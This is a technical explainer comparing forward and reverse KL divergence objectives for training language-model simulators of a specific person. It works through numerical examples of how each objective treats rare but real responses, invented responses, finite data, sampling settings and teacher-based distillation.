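# Forward versus reverse KL divergence objectives when training simulators of a specific person

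## The person's distribution of responses and the two ways to measure distance from it

A simulator of a specific person is a language model trained to produce the responses that person would give. Given an email, a question or a draft plan, it should match both what the person would say and how they would say it. Developers use simulated people to train and test AI assistants, and social scientists use them as stand-ins for survey respondents. A simulator of one person must meet a stricter standard than sounding human. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) proposes asking human judges, some of whom know the person well, whether they can tell the model's responses from the person's own.

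Training a simulator requires a measure of how far its answers are from the person's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory that compares two probability distributions. The divergence from the person to the simulator (forward KL) generally differs from the divergence from the simulator to the person (reverse KL), so a simulator can look good by one and poor by the other. The two differ mostly on unusual answers, both those the person rarely gives and those she would never give.

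### How a language model comes to a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line segment cut into pieces, one for each word, with lengths proportional to the words' probabilities. If the most probable word has a probability of 0.45, the dart lands on a different word 55% of the time.

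The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. So for any context x, the model defines a distribution over complete responses, written q(y|x), which describes how often the model gives response y in context x. Sampling settings change this distribution. Lowering the temperature or excluding the least probable tokens shifts probability toward common responses, so q here means the distribution after all such settings are applied.

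The probabilities come from training in stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text by many authors. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe the result as a mixture over speakers. Sampling from it amounts to picking a plausible speaker for the context, in some state of mind, and then picking what that speaker would say. They tested this idea by comparing how predictable human text and the model's own output are to the model. If the model has captured how people write, the two should be about equally predictable. They were close to equal for pretrained models on five collections of dialogue. For versions of the same models that had been further tuned as assistants, the model's own output was very predictable and human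 text was much less so.

Fine-tuning is any further training after pretraining, usually on far less data. To simulate one person, fine-tuning has to narrow the pretrained model's mixture of speakers to that person.

### Why the target is a distribution

A person can respond to the same situation in different ways, even in very simple tasks, so there is no single response for the simulator to reproduce. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which participants chose between the same two gambles more than once. When the gambles had similar expected value, participants reversed their choice on about a quarter of the repeats. Some of that is drift, since people tend to become more cautious as they repeat such choices, but after allowing for drift, more than 14% of repeated responses were still inconsistent. Those participants had complete information and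 only two options, whereas someone writing a reply in her own words can vary it in many more ways.

The target is therefore the person's distribution, p(y|x): how often the person would give response y if someone could put context x to her afresh many times. The word "afresh" matters. Sanborn and colleagues stress that a person's successive answers are not independent, since each tends to resemble the one before, so literally asking her a hundred times in a row would not yield a hundred clean draws. (Experimenters do question the same people repeatedly, with precautions.)

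Whatever the context leaves out, the distribution averages over. Write z for the person's state at the moment of answering: her mood, how much time she has, what she happened to read that morning. Then

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

which has the same form as the mixture that Kang and colleagues write down for pretrained models, with the states of one person in place of a crowd of speakers. If p gives some answer 5%, that need not mean she rolls a mental die. She may give it every time she is in a certain frame of mind, and be in that frame of mind one day in twenty. For the simulator the two cases are the same unless the context carries a clue to the state.

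The data show almost none of this distribution directly. A mailbox with a thousand emails and their replies contains only one response to each email. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, point out that earlier simulators learned by matching that single recorded response, although the person could have said many other things in the same context. A response the person would give 5% of the time in some context has a 95% chance of being absent from the data for that context.

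A model may still be able to learn the person's distribution from one response per situation. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) treats the same problem in the sciences, where a model must learn a whole distribution for each observation from one sample per observation. A large number of observations makes up for the missing repeats, because the model interpolates between similar ones. This works only if the underlying relation varies smoothly from one observation to the next, which may not always hold for a person. Her habit of adding caveats probably carries over smoothly from one email to another, but whether she objects to a plan may depend on one number in it.

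### Rare answers, slips and bad records

Suppose the record shows the person rejecting a kind of plan she nearly always approves. She may have seen a flaw and meant the rejection, in which case it is a real response with low but non-zero probability under her distribution. Or she may have replied to the wrong email, which would be a slip. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as the error of doing something one did not intend. Or she may have approved the plan, and a transcription fault or an assistant writing from her account put a rejection into the file.

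The last case is the easiest in principle, because she never gave that response and so it doesn't belong in p. Slips are harder because she did give those responses, and a simulator meant to predict the messages people will receive from her should reproduce them. But most builders want to know what the person thinks, and for that purpose slips contaminate the data.

Slips probably account for a small part of the inconsistency in the gambling experiments, and the rest comes from the deliberation itself. If people just pressed the wrong key now and then, they would do so at about the same rate whatever the options were. But they reverse about 25% of close choices, and when one gamble is plainly better, the rate falls to 2.39% in one study that Sanborn and colleagues cite and 5.48% in another. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) makes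 a similar distinction, attributing inconsistent choices either to preferences that depend on the person's state or to errors in responding.

The most direct way to test an individual record is to ask the person about it again. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither, and wrote a reason for each label. A month or more later, the same annotators reviewed all the labels and reasons, including their own, without names attached. They upheld 88.57% of their own labels. One of the rejected labels marked a sentence about Jesuits converting local residents as following from a sentence that said they had made little effort to do so. The reason attached to it was about a speaker who does not understand, and looks very much like it was meant for another pair.

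*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these data. On ambiguous items, the odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times higher, but the odds that the annotator later disowned the label were, if anything, lower (an odds ratio of 0.68). The factor of nine is partly built in, because the marker of ambiguity comes from the pattern of annotations itself. Still, the contrast shows that an answer that is unusual among people is not necessarily a mistake by the person who gave it. A simulator builder who deletes all unusual answers to clean the data will remove rare but real responses along with the mistakes.

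In this test, the annotators saw one another's reasons during the review, so the study may have counted some changes of mind as errors. The test also can't be run on the mailbox of a person who is unavailable.

### Forward and reverse KL

Both divergences average the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. Forward KL takes the average over the person's responses:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y|x) · log [ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ]

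Reverse KL takes it over the simulator's responses:

KL(q‖p) = Σ_y q(y|x) · log [ q(y|x) / p(y|x) ]

With natural logarithms, both divergences are measured in nats. Single terms in either sum can be negative, but the total never is, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A simulator that reproduced the person's distribution perfectly would therefore be best by both measures. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) notes that the two directions lead to different results when the model lacks the capacity to match the target or the optimisation falls short. A simulator of a person will normally fail to match the target exactly, because the data contain only one response per context.

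The weight in front of the logarithm determines which errors make each sum large. In forward KL the weight is p, so each response counts in proportion to how often the person gives it. The sum is large when the simulator rarely gives responses that the person often gives, and infinite when the simulator assigns zero probability to anything she might say. In reverse KL the weight is q, so each response counts in proportion to how often the simulator gives it. The sum is large when the simulator often gives responses that the person rarely gives, and infinite when the simulator might say something she never would.

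Dax and colleagues illustrate the consequence by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two humps. The forward fit covers both humps and the region between them, where the target has little probability. The reverse fit covers only one hump. The forward tendency is usually called mass-covering, because it gives some probability to everything the target does but also puts extra probability elsewhere. The reverse tendency is called mode-seeking, because it concentrates on the target's common responses and drops the rest.

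The weights also determine where the samples must come from. Forward KL averages over p, so it needs samples from the person, and her recorded replies are such samples. Each one then needs a value of log q, which the model can compute. The log p term does not depend on the simulator, so training can ignore it and minimise forward KL without knowing the value of the divergence. Reverse KL averages over q, so it needs samples from the simulator, which are easy to generate in unlimited numbers. But each sample then needs a value for p, the probability that the person would have given that reply. Her recorded replies do not include this probability, so any method that uses reverse KL needs a substitute for it.

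This difficulty doesn't arise in distillation, where a small student model learns from a larger teacher model. The teacher provides both samples and their probabilities, so *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) can define both forward and reverse KL between the two models token by token. A person provides only samples, which limits the choice of objective. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* gives a short proof that, among the f-divergences, a broad family of measures built from the ratio p/q, forward KL is the only one whose gradient can be estimated from the target's samples without the target's probabilities.

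### A worked example: approving a colleague's plan

A colleague sends the person a plan and asks her to approve it. Her possible replies fall into four kinds. She approves with her usual caveat (A), asks for more data (B), rejects the plan over a hidden flaw (C), or returns a line of bland praise (D). The C replies are considered ones that she would stand by later. Each kind covers many different wordings, and grouping them keeps the sums short. (Grouping can only lower a KL divergence, so the true distances between full texts are at least as large.)

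| Reply | Person | Pretrained model | Broad simulator | Narrow simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: approves with the usual caveat | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| B: asks for more data | 0.249 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.2585 |
| C: rejects over a hidden flaw | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| D: bland praise | 0.001 | 0.399 | 0.10 | 0.0005 |

The pretrained model's probability of 0.399 for praise reflects all the other people in its training text who answer such requests with a compliment. The model's distribution is far from this person's by either measure, at 0.636 nats for forward KL and 2.118 nats for reverse KL.

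The broad and narrow simulators are both attempts to improve on it, and each gets something badly wrong. The narrow one gives the rejection once in a thousand replies, while the person gives it once in twenty. This is an omission, where the simulator gives a rare but real response far less often than the person does. The broad one gives the rejection exactly as often as the person, but it returns bland praise one time in ten, while the person does so one time in a thousand. This is an invention, where the simulator noticeably often gives a response the person would practically never give. Kang and colleagues use similar terms for whole populations, "recall failure" for human text that a model misses and "precision failure" for text that humans rarely produce.

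Here is forward KL, term by term:

| Reply | Broad simulator | Narrow simulator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 · ln(0.70/0.62) = 0.0850 | 0.70 · ln(0.70/0.74) = −0.0389 |
| B | 0.249 · ln(0.249/0.23) = 0.0198 | 0.249 · ln(0.249/0.2585) = −0.0093 |
| C | 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.05) = 0 | 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.001) = 0.1956 |
| D | 0.001 · ln(0.001/0.10) = −0.0046 | 0.001 · ln(0.001/0.0005) = 0.0007 |
| Total | 0.100 | 0.148 |

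And reverse KL:

| Reply | Broad simulator | Narrow simulator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 · ln(0.62/0.70) = −0.0752 | 0.74 · ln(0.74/0.70) = 0.0411 |
| B | 0.23 · ln(0.23/0.249) = −0.0183 | 0.2585 · ln(0.2585/0.249) = 0.0097 |
| C | 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.05) = 0 | 0.001 · ln(0.001/0.05) = −0.0039 |
| D | 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.001) = 0.4605 | 0.0005 · ln(0.0005/0.001) = −0.0003 |
| Total | 0.367 | 0.047 |

By forward KL the broad simulator is closer to the person. By reverse KL the narrow one is, and by a wide margin.

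In the D row of the forward table, the broad simulator praises a hundred times too often, yet the term for praise is slightly negative, which lowers the total. The penalty for the extra praise appears under A and B, because the simulator takes the probability from those responses. More generally, suppose a simulator reduces the probability of everything the person says by the same fraction ε and gives that probability to things she never says. Its forward KL is then −ln(1−ε), or 0.105 nats when ε is 0.10. This doesn't depend on what the invented responses are, so the penalty is the same for a mildly uncharacteristic compliment as for a reply in a language she does not speak.

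Reverse KL also has a weakness, which is that it barely penalizes a simulator for leaving out a rare response. Suppose a simulator never gives a response that the person gives with probability δ, and its other probabilities are the person's own, scaled up proportionally to sum to 1. Its reverse KL is −ln(1−δ), which for a 5% response is 0.051 nats. This penalty is the same whether the missing response is a verbal tic or the one objection that would have stopped a bad plan.

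Each measure heavily penalizes the error that the other penalizes lightly, and the penalty has no upper limit. If the narrow simulator gave the rejection once in a million replies instead of once in a thousand, the C term in its forward KL would rise from 0.196 to 0.541. If the person gave bland praise once in a million replies, the D term in the broad simulator's reverse KL would rise from 0.461 to 1.151.

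Whether the two measures rank the simulators differently depends on the sizes of the two errors as well as their kinds. If the broad simulator's probabilities were instead 0.692, 0.248, 0.05 and 0.01, so that it praised only one time in a hundred, its forward KL would be 0.007 and its reverse KL 0.014, both lower than the narrow simulator's.

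## Maximum likelihood training and what it does to rare responses

Most builders train a simulator by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts a pretrained model's parameters to make the person's recorded replies as probable as possible. This is maximum likelihood training, and it amounts to minimising forward KL, the measure by which the broad simulator in the worked example beat the narrow one. With unlimited data, it would in principle preserve rare but real responses, but a mailbox contains a limited number of replies.

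### Why likelihood training minimises forward KL

The training loss for a single record is −log q(y|x), which is small when the model gives the recorded reply a high probability. A reply's probability is a product over its tokens, so this loss is a sum with one term per token. The average loss over all records is the cross-entropy loss.

Suppose first that the person supplied an unlimited number of replies to each context. The average loss in context x would settle at −Σ_y p(y|x) · log q(y|x), which is one of the two parts of forward KL:

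KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y|x) · log p(y|x) − Σ_y p(y|x) · log q(y|x)

The first sum is minus the entropy of the person's distribution, where entropy measures how varied her replies are. Training can't change this sum, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers forward KL by the same amount. Lambert goes through the same steps for SFT in general in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training.

In the worked example, the person's entropy is 0.753 nats. The cross-entropy is 0.853 for the broad simulator and 0.901 for the narrow one, and subtracting 0.753 gives forward KL values of 0.100 and 0.148. A developer sees only the cross-entropies. He can tell from them that the broad simulator is closer to the person, even with its bland praise, but he can't tell how far either one is from her without knowing her entropy.

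Lambert's derivation gives the forward KL to the distribution of the data. When the data is a fixed file, this is the file's distribution, which may differ a good deal from the person's. If the file holds one reply per email, the model that fits it best gives each recorded reply a probability of 1 and every other reply 0. Its training loss is zero, but it has lost all the variety in the person's replies. Much of the disagreement about whether SFT preserves rare responses comes down to whether the training in question approaches the person's distribution or the file's.

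### The gradient at a single token

At each position the model computes a score z_v (a logit) for every token v in the vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, q(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u). If the record contains token w, the derivative of −log q(w) with respect to z_v is q(v) − 1 when v is w, and q(v) for every other token. Averaging over the tokens the person might have written gives

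∂(loss)/∂z_v = q(v) − p(v)

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) derives the same expression for a small model learning from a larger one, with the larger model's probability in place of the person's. Training moves each score against its gradient, so a token's score rises whenever the simulator gives it less probability than the person does.

If we treat the four replies in the worked example as single tokens and start from the pretrained model, the gradient for the rejection is 0.001 − 0.05 = −0.049, so training raises its score. For bland praise the gradient is 0.399 − 0.001 = 0.398, so training lowers that score much faster. If the pretrained model had given the rejection only once in a million replies, the gradient would have been −0.049999, so a tiny starting probability doesn't weaken the upward push. But the log-odds of the rejection would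 then have to rise by about 10.9 to reach her 5%, compared with 4.0 from a start of one in a thousand.

Maximum likelihood training raises the simulator's rejection rate through rare, large updates. She rejects the plan in 5% of records, and each of these raises the rejection's score by 0.999. Each of the other records lowers it by 0.001. As the simulator rejects more often, the decreases grow, and they exactly balance the increases when its rejection rate equals hers.

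The same formula explains why invented replies persist. The gradient on bland praise falls from 0.398 at the start to 0.099 when praise makes up one reply in ten, and to 0.009 when it makes up one in a hundred, so training removes most of the excess early and the rest slowly.

An experiment by Piskorz and colleagues gives some support for the covering property. They trained one-billion-parameter models to imitate eight-billion-parameter teachers on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. When the small models generated the training text themselves, the forward-KL and reverse-KL models solved about as many puzzles on the first attempt. With ten attempts per puzzle, the forward-KL models solved significantly more, which suggests they had kept more of the teacher's different ways of solving the puzzles. This result may not carry over to simulating a person, because the teacher supplied a probability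 for every token at every position, while a person's text contains only the token they chose.

### What a finite record leaves out

Suppose the mailbox contains her replies to 20 similar requests, and she has a 5% chance of rejecting each. The chance that none of the 20 replies is a rejection is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A builder would need 59 such replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one rejection. The 20 replies could also overstate her rejection rate, since there is about a 7.5% chance that they include three or more rejections, at least three times her true rate.

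If the file contains no rejection, every record in it lowers the rejection's score. The model can then still produce the rejection only because it uses the same parameters in all contexts, so objections in other contexts can help. She may once have turned down a budget for a similar reason, and the pretraining data certainly included objections to plans. How much this helps depends on the smoothness condition discussed earlier.

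Small samples also affect how varied the output is overall. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measure variety by the collision probability C, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are the same. For the person in the worked example, C is 0.70² + 0.249² + 0.05² + 0.001² = 0.555. The broad simulator has a C of 0.450, so it repeats itself less than she does, while the narrow one has a C of 0.614 and repeats itself more.

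Now take a model that simply copies the frequencies in a sample of 20 replies. Its estimate of each frequency is correct on average. Its average collision probability is nevertheless 0.577, higher than hers, because squaring the frequencies turns random errors in either direction into extra repetition. With a sample of one reply it would be 1. Skobelev and colleagues give the general form, where b is the model's average error on each token over many training runs:

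average C(q) − C(p) = variance + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b

The variance between runs and the squared error can only add repetition. The last term can have either sign. It is negative when the model on average gives too little probability to the target's common responses, as happens when the model keeps much of a broad starting distribution. A shortage of data can therefore leave a model too narrow or too spread out.

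One experiment used two artificial languages whose probabilities were known exactly, training 100 small models at each of 100 sample sizes per language. In the language where training began from random parameters, the models spread probability too widely at the smallest sample sizes and were too repetitive at most of the larger ones. Those models were big enough to represent the language perfectly, so the excess spread came from the starting point and the lack of data. In a simulator of a person, the corresponding effect of the starting point is the pretrained model's tendency to produce bland praise.

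The same happened with real data. Four language models wrote 32 programs for each of a set of coding problems, and Skobelev and colleagues compared how similar the programs were to one another with how similar human solutions were. At first, two models were too varied and two were too repetitive, but fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four closer to the human level. In fine-tuning on pooled answers from three opinion surveys, one model first moved away from the human level, but all four were within 10% of it after roughly 3,000 examples.

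Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in collision probability is at most the square root of forward KL, so a model with low enough forward KL must have about the right amount of variety. But a model can have the right amount of variety and still give the wrong responses. For example, suppose a simulator copies the person except that it swaps the last two rows, giving bland praise 5% of the time and the rejection 0.1%. Its collision probability is exactly the same as hers, while its forward KL of 0.192 nats reflects the error. Evidence that SFT restores variety is therefore not enough to conclude that it restores the person's own rare responses.

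### When the model cannot fit the person

More data doesn't help if the model can't tell her situations apart. Suppose she rejects 5% of plans because one in twenty contains a column of figures that doesn't add up, which she always notices. A model that can add will learn to reject only those plans, but one that can't add has to give every plan the same probability of rejection because it can't distinguish the flawed plans from the sound ones.

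Maximum likelihood sets the model's probability of rejecting a plan at 5%, which matches her overall rate. Forward KL, averaged over plans, is then 0.05 · ln(1/0.05) + 0.95 · ln(1/0.95) = 0.199 nats. It would rise to 0.240 if the model rejected only 1% of plans, and it would be infinite if the model never rejected any. But the model rejects plans at random, so 95% of its rejections are of sound plans that she would have approved, and it approves 95% of the flawed ones.

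The simulator's total number of rejections across the whole mailbox would match the person's exactly. Fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks has the same effect. A simulator trained this way may look accurate in aggregate statistics but be useless for checking any particular plan.

### Over-training on single replies

SFT usually makes several passes over the file. If the model has enough capacity, repeated passes bring it closer to the file but, beyond some point, further from the person. In the gradient formula, the probability settled at 5% because some records raised it and others lowered it. When a context has only one recorded reply and the model can recognise that context, every update raises the probability of that reply.

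Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, a paper first posted in 2024, made this a central objection to cross-entropy. They describe each update as a transfer of score from all other tokens to the recorded one. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the record contains the third, the scores change in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. Where the record has "coffee", "tea" loses score along with the absurd alternatives, and the transfer continues until the recorded token has all the probability. (If the data had "tea" in some similar contexts, it would stop earlier.)

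GEM, an alternative to cross-entropy, mainly lowers the scores of the most probable tokens, which protects the improbable ones, and makes smaller adjustments once the recorded token is the most probable. After three epochs of fine-tuning, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had an output entropy of 0.42 with cross-entropy and 0.76 with GEM. Given 100 attempts at each coding problem, the GEM model solved 82.5% of the problems and the cross-entropy model solved 75.5%, while the average quality of a single attempt was practically the same.

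Extra variety helps in coding when it finds more solutions, but a simulator needs to match the person's variety, and GEM's objective favors a flatter distribution. With the setting used in those experiments, GEM's ideal result is the target distribution with every probability raised to the power 0.7 and rescaled to sum to 1. In the worked example, this gives 0.605, 0.293, 0.095 and 0.006, so the simulator would reject plans nearly twice as often as she does and give bland praise six times as often.

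Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, have since shown that GEM has the same gradient as cross-entropy applied to outputs at a rescaled temperature. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then normalizes the results to sum to 1, so a fully trained GEM model sampled at temperature 0.7 would in theory return the original distribution. They add that real fine-tuning stops before that point, so the two methods could still produce different models.

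They also repeated the comparison with cross-entropy on a wider range of models. The overlap between a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model's responses to short instructions, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 12.7 before SFT to 44.5 after it. Overlap rose for every model on two sets of prompts, except for one model on one set. With a loss that gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well, the Mistral figure rose only to 29.3, which fits their view that ordinary SFT neglects the rarer patterns in the data. *SED-SFT* (2026) takes a related approach, protecting variety only at tokens where the text could plausibly continue in different ways.

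Klypa and Cherednichenko conclude that loss of diversity is inherent to standard SFT, while Skobelev and colleagues conclude that SFT has no built-in direction. Klypa and Cherednichenko compare the tuned model with the pretrained one, whereas Skobelev and colleagues compare it with the source of the data. A pretrained model has learned from the writing of many people, so a good simulator of one person should be less varied than the model it came from. Some of the reported loss of diversity may also reflect a lack of diversity in the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two sets of fine-tuning data and finds that one removed 62% of the base model's diversity and the other 38%. The paper attributes the larger loss to the use of responses from only two teacher models.

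In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), a model learning to play games lost diversity within the first few epochs, much faster than its accuracy improved and by more than the gain in accuracy required. On balance, the evidence suggests that over-training is a real risk and that its size depends on the data and the number of passes. The obvious precaution is to hold out some of the person's replies and stop training when the loss on them begins to rise. This held-out loss estimates the cross-entropy between the person's distribution of replies and the model's, which the training loss measures less and less accurately as the model memorizes the training data.

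### Temperature and top-p sampling

Training may preserve a rare response only for the sampling settings to remove it. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, to make output more predictable, or use top-p sampling, which ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set from the top whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, and discards the rest. Here is what these settings do to a simulator that has learned the person's distribution perfectly, again treating each reply as one token:

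| Reply | As trained | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: approves with the usual caveat | 0.700 | 0.799 | 0.884 | 0.738 |
| B: asks for more data | 0.249 | 0.182 | 0.112 | 0.262 |
| C: rejects over a hidden flaw | 0.050 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0 |
| D: bland praise | 0.001 | 0.00007 | 0.000002 | 0 |

Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 reduces the rejection from one reply in 20 to about one in 54, and a temperature of 0.5 reduces it to one in 222. Top-p sampling at 0.9 removes it completely, because the two common replies already have a combined probability of 0.949. This makes the resulting simulator's forward KL infinite.

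People use these settings partly to remove nonsense, and with this simulator they do remove the bland praise. But the settings depend only on the simulator's probabilities. In the broad simulator, praise (0.10) is more probable than the rejection (0.05), so top-p sampling at 0.9 removes the real rejection and keeps the invented praise, whose probability rises slightly to 0.105.

Sampling settings such as top-p act on each token in turn, so whether a rare reply survives depends on how its low probability is spread across tokens. If a rejection branches off at a single word with a probability of 5%, top-p at 0.9 will usually remove it. A reply that takes three successive choices of about 37% each is equally rare but can pass through untouched. Distinctive phrasing may therefore survive while a flat "no" disappears.

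Raising the temperature doesn't restore what was lost in training. At a temperature of 1.5, the narrow simulator's rejections rise from 0.1% to 0.8%, but its bland praise also rises, from 0.05% to 0.5%. A temperature of 1 with no truncation is the natural choice for a simulator, and any nonsense it then produces is a fault to fix in training.

### Training models to sample from a stated distribution

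Nobody can check whether a simulator has learned the right probabilities for a person's responses. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) studied a task with known probabilities. They asked models for one random number from a stated distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4. They fine-tuned 12 models from four families, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on 24 types of distribution and tested them on 12 others.

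The study compared a soft-target objective with a hard-target one. The soft-target version computes the correct probability of every possible next token at each point in the number and minimises the forward KL from those probabilities to the model's. The hard-target version draws numbers from the distribution and trains on them with ordinary cross-entropy. Only the hard-target version carries over to simulating a real person, because the person's true response probabilities are unknown.

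Both versions of fine-tuning reduced the distance between the models' samples and the correct distribution, by a median factor of two to four on the new types. The hard-target version took about ten times as many updates in the main runs, but with equal numbers of updates the two were statistically indistinguishable. Adjusting the original models' temperature outperformed both fine-tuned versions only for the smallest model, even with the best temperature chosen for each prompt after the fact.

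So samples alone can teach a model the right probabilities, as the derivation predicts. But the conditions were easier than learning from a mailbox. Each training prompt stated the distribution explicitly and came with 32 fresh draws over the course of training, whereas an email has only one reply and doesn't state the distribution it was drawn from.

Some of the benefit carried over to ordinary language. When the researchers asked for things like a random city or animal, 11% of the answers from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were distinct before training, 36% after hard-target training and 49% after soft-target training. The share rose for eight of the 12 models and fell for Qwen3's smallest model and both Llama models. GPT-OSS-20B gave more distinct answers on a benchmark of open-ended prompts, but its score for useful variety fell from 3.79 to 2.62 with hard targets and 2.18 with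 soft ones.

The training most clearly harmed arithmetic, with scores on school word problems falling substantially. Scores on a combined test of general skills also fell for most models, although several of the larger ones improved. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on short answers without reasoning makes models less likely to work problems through. The models predicted ordinary text as well as before or better in nearly all cases, so the training had not simply flattened their probabilities. But if a simulator is modeling someone whose rare rejections depend on checking the figures, weaker arithmetic could make it miss more of those rejections than better calibration preserves.

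## Reverse KL and the missing probabilities of a real person

Maximum likelihood training is slow to remove the last few invented replies. Reverse KL would remove them faster, but it does little to restore a rare response that the simulator has already lost. It also needs a substitute for the person's own probabilities, which her records do not contain.

### The reverse-KL gradient at a single token

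The derivation uses the same scores z_v and softmax as before. Raising z_v changes every probability a little: q(v) grows at the rate q(v)(1 − q(v)), and every other q(u) shrinks at the rate q(u)q(v). The derivative of Σ_u q(u) · log[q(u)/p(u)] is

Σ_u [∂q(u)/∂z_v] · (log[q(u)/p(u)] + 1)

The 1 drops out because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes sum to zero. Putting in the rates leaves

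∂KL(q‖p)/∂z_v = q(v) · ( log[q(v)/p(v)] − KL(q‖p) )

*Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula. The bracket contains the difference between a token's log ratio and the average log ratio, which is the divergence. Training lowers the scores of tokens whose log ratio is above the average and raises the scores of those below it. The q(v) in front scales this correction by how often the simulator produces the token.

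Here are the gradients in the worked example, starting from the pretrained model and treating each reply as one token. A negative gradient means training raises the score.

| Reply | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| A: approves with the usual caveat | −0.300 | −1.071 |
| B: asks for more data | −0.049 | −0.467 |
| C: rejects over a hidden flaw | −0.049 | −0.006 |
| D: bland praise | 0.398 | 1.545 |

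Reverse KL pushes the bland praise down almost four times as hard as forward KL does, but it pushes the rejection up only about an eighth as hard. If the pretrained model had given the rejection once in a million replies, the forward gradient would still be about −0.05, while the reverse gradient would be −0.000013.

When reverse KL training works from samples, the simulator writes a reply and receives a reward of log p − log q. A rejection would earn a large reward, but only if the simulator writes one. If one in a thousand of its replies is a rejection, a batch of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. Under forward KL, the samples come from the person, so 5% of them are rejections however rarely the simulator writes one.

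Omissions therefore take much longer to repair. Suppose the other three replies are already in her proportions and training takes small steps along the gradient. To raise the rejection rate from 0.1% to 2.5%, half of hers, reverse KL needs more than four times as many steps as forward KL. From a start of one in a million, it needs more than 400 times as many. (Common optimisers rescale their updates, so the counts in a real run would differ.)

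For an invention, the log ratio in the bracket grows without limit as p falls. The broad simulator gives praise in 10% of its replies, and the gradient on that praise is 0.424 under reverse KL and 0.099 under forward KL. If she praised once in a million replies instead of once in a thousand, the reverse gradient would rise to 1.046 and the forward gradient would barely change. Piskorz and colleagues note that such large corrections can destabilise training. When they switched off gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, performance under reverse KL fell substantially, while forward KL remained effective.

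When q is near p, log(q/p) is approximately (q − p)/q and the divergence is close to zero, so the reverse gradient reduces to q − p, the same as the forward gradient. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) proves this in general. The choice of direction matters when the simulator starts far from the person or can't fit her.

### Why the records cannot supply the probabilities

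To score a simulated reply such as "Looks good, thanks for sharing" under reverse KL, a developer needs the probability that the real person would have sent exactly those words. Counting the replies in her mailbox doesn't help, because almost any particular text has a frequency of zero there. If the developer used those frequencies as p, the reverse KL would be infinite for any simulator that did more than repeat recorded replies. Even if she were available to say whether a text sounds like her, her answer would be a rating, not a probability. Forward KL avoids this problem because it needs only samples of her replies.

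A discriminator trained to tell the person's replies from the simulator's can substitute for the missing probabilities by estimating the ratio p/q. A reward function, combined with a penalty for diverging from a reference model, implies its own target distribution. The most direct substitute is a teacher model that assigns a probability to any text.

Write t(y|x) for the substitute's probability. Then the objective that training actually minimises is

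KL(q‖t) = KL(q‖p) + Σ_y q(y|x) · log [ p(y|x) / t(y|x) ]

The second sum is the error from using the substitute t in place of p. It lowers the penalty on every response whose probability t overstates. Suppose t gives bland praise 10% of the time and the real person gives it 0.1% of the time. A simulator that also gives it 10% of the time would incur a penalty of ln(0.10/0.001), or 4.6 nats, for each such reply if it were trained against p, but it incurs none when trained against t. The training loss is lowest when the simulator matches t exactly.

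### A teacher that has the person's records

In the teacher version, a developer puts the person's emails, notes and past decisions into the prompt of a large model. For any new email and any draft reply, that model computes a probability for every token. A smaller student model has only the new email in its prompt and learns to match those probabilities. The student takes little compute to run and doesn't need the records in its prompt, and the developer can train it on any number of emails the person never answered.

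This supplies the missing probabilities, so the developer can choose either direction. But neither direction can correct what the teacher gets wrong about her. A student that matched the broad simulator as its teacher would return bland praise one time in ten, and one that matched the narrow simulator would reject one plan in a thousand, when she rejects 5%.

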